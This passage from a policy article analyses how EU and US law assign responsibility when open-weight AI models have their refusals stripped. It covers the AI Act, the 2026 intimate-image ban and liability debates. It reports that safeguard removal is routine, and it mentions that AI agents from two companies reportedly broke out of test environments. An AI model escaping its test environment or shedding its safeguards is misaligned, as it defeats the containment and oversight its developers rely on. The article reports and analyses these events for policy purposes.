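| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

To qualify as open source, a model must have published weights and basic public information about its structure and use. Its licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. Licences that allow only research, or that require extra permission above a certain number of users, do not qualify. Llama 3.1's rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users would presumably disqualify it, whereas Muse Glimmer's Apache licence should be acceptable.

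The Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, which the Open Source Definition would not. It is unclear whether a developer could also ban the removal of safeguards, because the Commission expects everyone to be free to alter the model.

The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. A provider may contest this, but the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

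A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess its risks throughout the model's life. The guidelines do not explicitly require tests on a version with its refusals removed, but the Commission's reasoning suggests that providers should run them. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such modifications will change the risk. Providers can foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, as Weidmann did with Gemma 4. A provider that tests only the version it publishes would therefore struggle to claim that it had assessed the foreseeable risks.

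Some duties are hard to carry out after an open release. For example, providers must report serious incidents, but they will not hear about most incidents involving copies that run offline.

A developer can avoid being the model's provider by clearly excluding the EU from its release, as long as the exclusion also covers products that other companies build on the model and sell there. A company that sells such a product in the EU despite the exclusion becomes the model's provider. The Llama 4 clause that withholds the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU may not be enough, because it restricts users by where they are based, not by where they sell their products.

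### Companies and people who use a variant

A company that sells a product built on a modified model is normally the provider of that product, which the Act calls an "AI system", even if it did not change the weights itself. If the product is a chatbot, for instance, the company must make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

The duties are heavier for "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants. They apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A company that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one takes over as its provider. The original provider then has to share documentation, known faults and some technical access. It is exempt if it clearly stated beforehand that nobody should make its system high-risk, and many developers will probably include such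 a statement.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December to comply. They break the ban if they supply a system for this purpose, or if they supply one that lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable result "without requiring significant technical modification". Users break it only if they use a system to make this material, including by getting around its safeguards.

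The ban has no computing threshold, so someone who offers a web tool built on a slightly modified image model could break it. A company could also break it with an unmodified model, because most of the image-editing models that AI Forensics tested would undress a person on request. A company that put one online without further checks would have little defence.

The original developer's position depends on what counts as a "significant" modification, which the regulation doesn't define. A developer could argue that any change to the weights is significant, but a regulator could reply that a change a free program can make in ten minutes is trivial. It is also unclear how the ban applies to someone who publishes only weights, because it covers AI systems, which normally include software around the model. When a provider learns that people are getting around its safeguards, the regulation calls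 only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for victims, which the European Commission's guidelines do not. It treats software as a product, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law. Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. But free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so someone harmed by a hobbyist's variant may have no claim against the hobbyist under the directive.

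After the Financial Times report on Heretic, the law firm Akerman advised companies to treat their own controls, rather than a model's safety training, as the main protection for any open-weight model they run. It suggested checking who can alter the weights and whether suppliers' products might contain an altered model. This seems wise, because a modifier below the one-third threshold has no duty under the Act to tell these companies about the changes.

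### Ordering a withdrawal or recall

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its strongest power, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, is to request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

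The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from the organisations that use it, or to disable it. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would presumably mean closing the official download page and any service the developer runs in the EU, and recall would mean asking everyone with a copy to delete it.

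The Commission can send an Article 93 request only to a model's provider. Most people who publish variants with the safeguards removed are not providers under the one-third test. The sites that store their files are not providers either. The Commission would have to rely on the original developer, who cannot delete private copies, as Microsoft's and Runway's withdrawals showed. Companies that sell products in the EU are easier to reach, because national authorities supervise most AI systems and can act against a product built on the model.

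The Commission has so far used milder powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

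In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked them for information. The case concerns the companies' own AI agents, which broke out of test environments, and doesn't involve modified models. The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

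It also has less influence over older models for now. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before 2 August 2025. These include Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the models in the Financial Times tests.

### The United States

In late April 2026, NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre, showed members of the House of Representatives AI models with their safeguards removed, according to a Politico report cited by NPR. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said it was "frightening" how readily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. Police can already act against an illegal market, but Congress would probably need to pass a new law to restrict files shared openly on well-known sites.

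California's law on the most advanced AI models, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Developers who train an existing model further must count both the original and the additional training toward this threshold. But the law does not expressly make the original developer answerable for what other people's modified versions do.

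An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take "reasonable care" to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, so a developer would normally have remained responsible for a version with its refusals removed. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

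The law firm Akerman expects policymakers in the United States, the EU and Britain to reconsider whether open-weight models need export-style controls like those on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

### Whether the original developer should be responsible

Supporters of developer responsibility can point out that a company publishes its weights knowing that somebody will remove the safeguards, perhaps within hours, and that it has the staff and money to test for this in advance. Modifiers are often anonymous and may be unable to compensate anyone. If the law excuses the developer, a victim may have nobody to sue, and the developer has less reason to pay for precautions such as filtering its training data.

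Critics usually object that holding developers liable for modified models would punish them for other people's choices. A company can't see what strangers do with their copies, let alone stop them. Unlimited liability would be hardest on universities and small companies, which could not afford the claims, and it would give large companies a good reason to keep their weights private.

Weidmann, Heretic's creator, made a broader version of this argument. He told NPR that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals will inevitably use them too. If only powerful people had unrestricted models, he said, it would "lock in power structures forever". The comparison with search engines is fair when a model repeats what anyone could look up, but much weaker if the model can guide a beginner through work that would otherwise need an expert.

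Holding developers to reasonable care would answer much of the objection, because they would be judged on decisions they control. A company could show that it had been careful if it had tested a version of its model with the refusals removed, found that it added little danger and published the results, even if somebody later misused a copy. If developers were liable for every crime committed with a derivative, the law would treat that company the same as one that had tested only the official version and so could not show this.

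A victim would still have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm. That is difficult when the model ran offline and the criminal could have used a similar one from another company. A merged model may combine weights from several developers, each of which tested its own model carefully but never tested the combination.
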